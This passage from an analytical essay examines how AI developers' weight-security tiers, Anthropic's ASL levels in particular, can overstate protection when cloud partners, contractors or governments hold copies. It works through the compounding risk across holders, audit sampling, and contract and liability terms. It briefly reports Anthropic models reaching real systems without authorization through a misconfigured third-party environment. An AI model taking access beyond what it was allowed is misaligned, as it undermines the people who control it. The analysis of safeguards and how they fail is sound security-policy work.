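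Version 3.4 also lacks the clause on third-party environments, which version 2.2 included under protection against theft and again under protection against misuse. Anthropic does promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls" that the policy does not list. If those protections covered partners in 2025, the promise can fairly be read as covering partners now, but that reading now depends on Clinton's assurance rather than a published criterion.

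Two passages still concern partners. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. Anthropic may also remove material from its public reports to meet contractual obligations to third parties, so an agreement with a cloud company could keep the public from learning how that company guards the weights.

Much of the detail that used to be in the policy now belongs in Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Anthropic must keep to the protections it describes there or report any noteworthy departure. The first report, from February 2026, has an appendix of about two pages on weight security. Outside review is required only if a report both covers a model capable of largely automating AI research and withholds a great deal from the public, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees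 Anthropic, asks for it. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

Anthropic also changed its plans for more dangerous models. Under version 2.2, the next tier, ASL-4, would have protected weights against theft by states. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends security of roughly RAND's SL4 to the whole industry but does not commit to reaching it alone. It adds that developers all bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Google builds rival models and hosts Claude, so under such a regime Anthropic could stop treating it as a threat.

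Williams and Freund say that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections, and they came to see the rewrite more favourably than they had at first. If they are right, Claude's weights were as safe in March 2026 as they had been in January. But outsiders had lost a standard for checking the security of the copies held by partners.

### Conditions under which a tier misleads

A developer can describe its tier honestly and still leave readers with the wrong idea of how safe the weights are if a copy leaves the systems it assessed. In its report on introducing ASL-3, Anthropic mentions limits on outgoing network traffic, control over the software on its own equipment, and a rule that two people must authorize certain actions. These are good defences against anyone who has to go through Anthropic's systems. But a cloud technician who takes data straight from a server creates no traffic for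 Anthropic to limit and asks nobody there for permission, so the same controls could be fully in force at both companies and still do little at the cloud provider.

Developers can also be wrong about what happens at a partner. In three incidents, Anthropic's models got into real computer systems without authorization. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the incidents to a configuration error in a third party's test environment that gave the models internet access. No weights were lost, but Anthropic had relied on that environment being isolated when it was not.

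A longer lapse came to light in August 2026. ASL-3 also includes filters that block dangerous answers, and the rud.is security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in them that Anthropic had not noticed at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the scale in its title. This was a failure to prevent misuse, not a theft. The ASL-3 label stayed the same during those months, although some of the protections it stood for were missing.

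Exclusions that make sense for a developer's own staff can become much wider when partners hold copies of the weights. Anthropic hires, trains and monitors its employees, so it can reasonably decide that the few who might steal weights add little risk. But it does not choose a cloud company's technicians. If the exclusion applies to them too, every new partner adds people whom the tier leaves out, while the published label stays the same.

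An exclusion can also weaken protection against attackers the tier does cover. One participant in the discussion of Habryka's post objected that criminals typically hack an employee and use that person's access. If the footnote excludes a large part of the technical staff, it is hard to see how Anthropic could be highly protected against organised crime. The objection is strong but not decisive, because requiring two people to approve an action stops both a dishonest employee and a criminal with one stolen login. The objection is stronger for a partner, where the developer doesn't know whether such a rule exists.

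Sometimes the threat is the holder itself or its government. A security tier describes how hard it would be for someone to break in, but a company that already runs the machines doesn't need to break in. A government can also order a company on its territory to hand over data. Version 2.2 excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, so theft by a government running such a programme was out of scope even if the cloud company did everything right.

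Who counts as a threat also depends on who is judging. A foreign government might worry much more about American officials having a model than about criminals stealing it. A security tier does not help judge that risk, because a US nuclear laboratory that runs the model with the developer's consent has not stolen it.

A security tier can also outlast the protection it describes if the developer cannot detect a loss or recall a copy. When contractors got access to Mythos Preview in 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic. The Next Web reports that the route had been open for several weeks and that Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of finding out. A developer has no comparable way to contain weights that have already been copied.

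Version 2.2 included a last resort of deleting a model's weights if Anthropic could not secure them. This works only on copies that Anthropic controls or can persuade a partner to delete. If a theft went unnoticed, every server might still meet ASL-3, and Anthropic could truthfully keep reporting that tier while the thief ran the model elsewhere.

Better detection would help. Anthropic's (2026) page about the policy still includes its 2024 plans for ASL-3, which included planting fake model weights that would set off an alarm if anyone touched them. A developer could ask partners to store such decoys too. They might catch an intruder searching the partner's network, but probably not an employee who knew which file the servers loaded.

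### When every holder passes but the group does not

A tier applies to one organisation or system at a time, but the risk that at least one copy is stolen grows with the number of holders. Suppose that each of 14 holders meets a tier that stops a serious attempt at theft 95% of the time. If an attacker tries all 14 and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, so the chance of losing at least one copy is about 51%.

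| Protection at each holder | One holder | Five holders | Fourteen holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 67% | 96% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 51% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

For the group of 14 to be as safe as one holder that stops 95% of attempts, each would need to stop about 99.6%. If each stopped only 95%, an inspector who checked them one by one against the 95% standard would pass them all and miss that the group falls short of it.

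The example assumes an attacker who can attack 14 holders. An attacker who can attack only three has about a 14% chance of success. If all the holders rely entirely on one shared defence, the chance stays at 5%. Fourteen independent attempts on a single holder would have the same chance of success, about 51%, as one attempt on each of 14 holders. Attempts on one holder are rarely independent, though, because the attacker meets the same defences each time and the holder may be more alert after the first.

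The 95% is an assumption, and the published wording doesn't specify a number. Anthropic defined ASL-2 in nearly the same words as RAND's SL2, as security that can "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". "Likely" could mean anything from slightly better than even odds to near certainty, and "most" means a system could meet the definition without adequate protection against some attackers. For ASL-3, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected" against "most attackers", again without a percentage.

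If a reader takes "likely" to mean 80%, 14 holders at that level would almost certainly lose a copy to anyone able to attack them all. At 99%, the group would be fairly safe. A developer with many partners could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing even a rough estimate for all the copies together.

### What contract terms can change

The developer can set conditions before it hands over weights, such as a right to audit the partner. An audit lets the developer assess the partner's machines as well as its own. This is probably the most useful condition for a careless but honest partner, because inspectors can find default passwords and missing updates before a thief does.

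Audits can miss a badly guarded site when there are many sites. Version 2.2 called for auditors to test a sample of the controls. If one of 14 sites is badly guarded and the auditors visit three at random, they have a 21% chance of visiting it. If they draw a new sample each year, the chance that they visit it at least once in three years is 51%. Audits also depend on records that the partner keeps. An executive who had ordered a theft could have the logs altered as well, which is why Habryka doubted that logs would help.

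A notice duty requires the partner to tell the developer promptly about a suspected break-in. If the thief has only an encrypted file, the developer may have time to withdraw the key. If the thief used a flaw that other holders share, the developer can warn them. But the duty begins only when the partner notices signs of a break-in, and a small firm might not notice for months. A partner that stole the weights itself would not report the theft.

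Deletion terms shorten the period during which a partner can lose a copy. If a partner with a 1% yearly risk of theft keeps a model for five years after it stops selling access, those years add almost 5 percentage points of avoidable risk. The partner can certify that it has deleted the weights, but the developer can't inspect a forgotten backup, so destroying the partner's decryption key is a better safeguard than a certificate.

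Making the partner liable for a theft gives it a reason to spend more on security. In the earlier example, a customer who would lose 5 in a theft reduced its risk only to 20%. If a contract required it to pay the developer another 45, it would lose 50 in a theft and would reduce the risk to 1/50, or 2%. If investigators could trace a stolen copy to the customer only one time in five, the expected payment would fall to 9, and the customer would reduce the risk only to 1/14, about 7%.

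A partner also cannot pay more than it owns. If the customer in the example had assets of only 20, it would stop at 5% whatever the contract required. A cloud company could pay far more, but it could also negotiate harder over the clause, and a developer that depends on its computing power may have to accept a low limit. Any payment would go to the developer, not to people harmed by a thief's use of the model.

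Governments are the hardest partners to bind by contract. A developer that wanted compensation from a government customer would usually have to sue in that government's own courts. Some governments can also order a cloud company to hand over weights and forbid it to tell anyone. To obey the law, the company would have to break its promise to notify the developer, and the developer would go on publishing the same security tier without knowing that anything had changed.
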